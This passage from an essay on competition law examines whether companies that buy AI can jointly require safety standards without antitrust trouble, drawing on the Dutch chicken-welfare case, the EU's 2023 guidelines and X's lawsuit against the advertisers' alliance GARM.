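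Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and processors jointly planned to replace ordinary supermarket chicken with meat from birds kept in somewhat better conditions. In 2015 the Dutch competition authority objected because it estimated that consumers valued the improvements at €0.82 per kilo of fillet but would have to pay €1.46 more. The supermarkets then set their own standards separately, and in 2020 the authority found that their chickens were kept in better conditions than the joint plan would have required.

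The European Commission's 2023 guidelines are more favorable to joint sustainability standards. They offer some protection if, among other conditions, participation is voluntary and open to all competitors, and members remain free to exceed the standard. In addition, either the participating companies must hold no more than 20 percent of the market, or the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. It is unclear whether an AI safety standard would count as a sustainability standard.

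Even an untested legal claim can break up a group of buyers. In August 2024 the social network X sued over the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, in which advertisers shared standards on what content their ads should not appear beside. X accused the advertisers of an illegal boycott. The alliance closed within days, before any court had ruled on the claim.

AI buyers can reduce their antitrust risk by letting an independent body set the standard, keeping prices and purchasing plans out of the discussions, and letting each company decide for itself whether to require the standard. The banks that helped Anthropic redesign its data retention took less risk than they would have by organizing a boycott, because they were working with the supplier on a product it wanted to sell them. Companies in the United States may also lobby together for a law that imposes the standard on every developer,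 since antitrust law generally doesn't apply to genuine joint appeals to the government.
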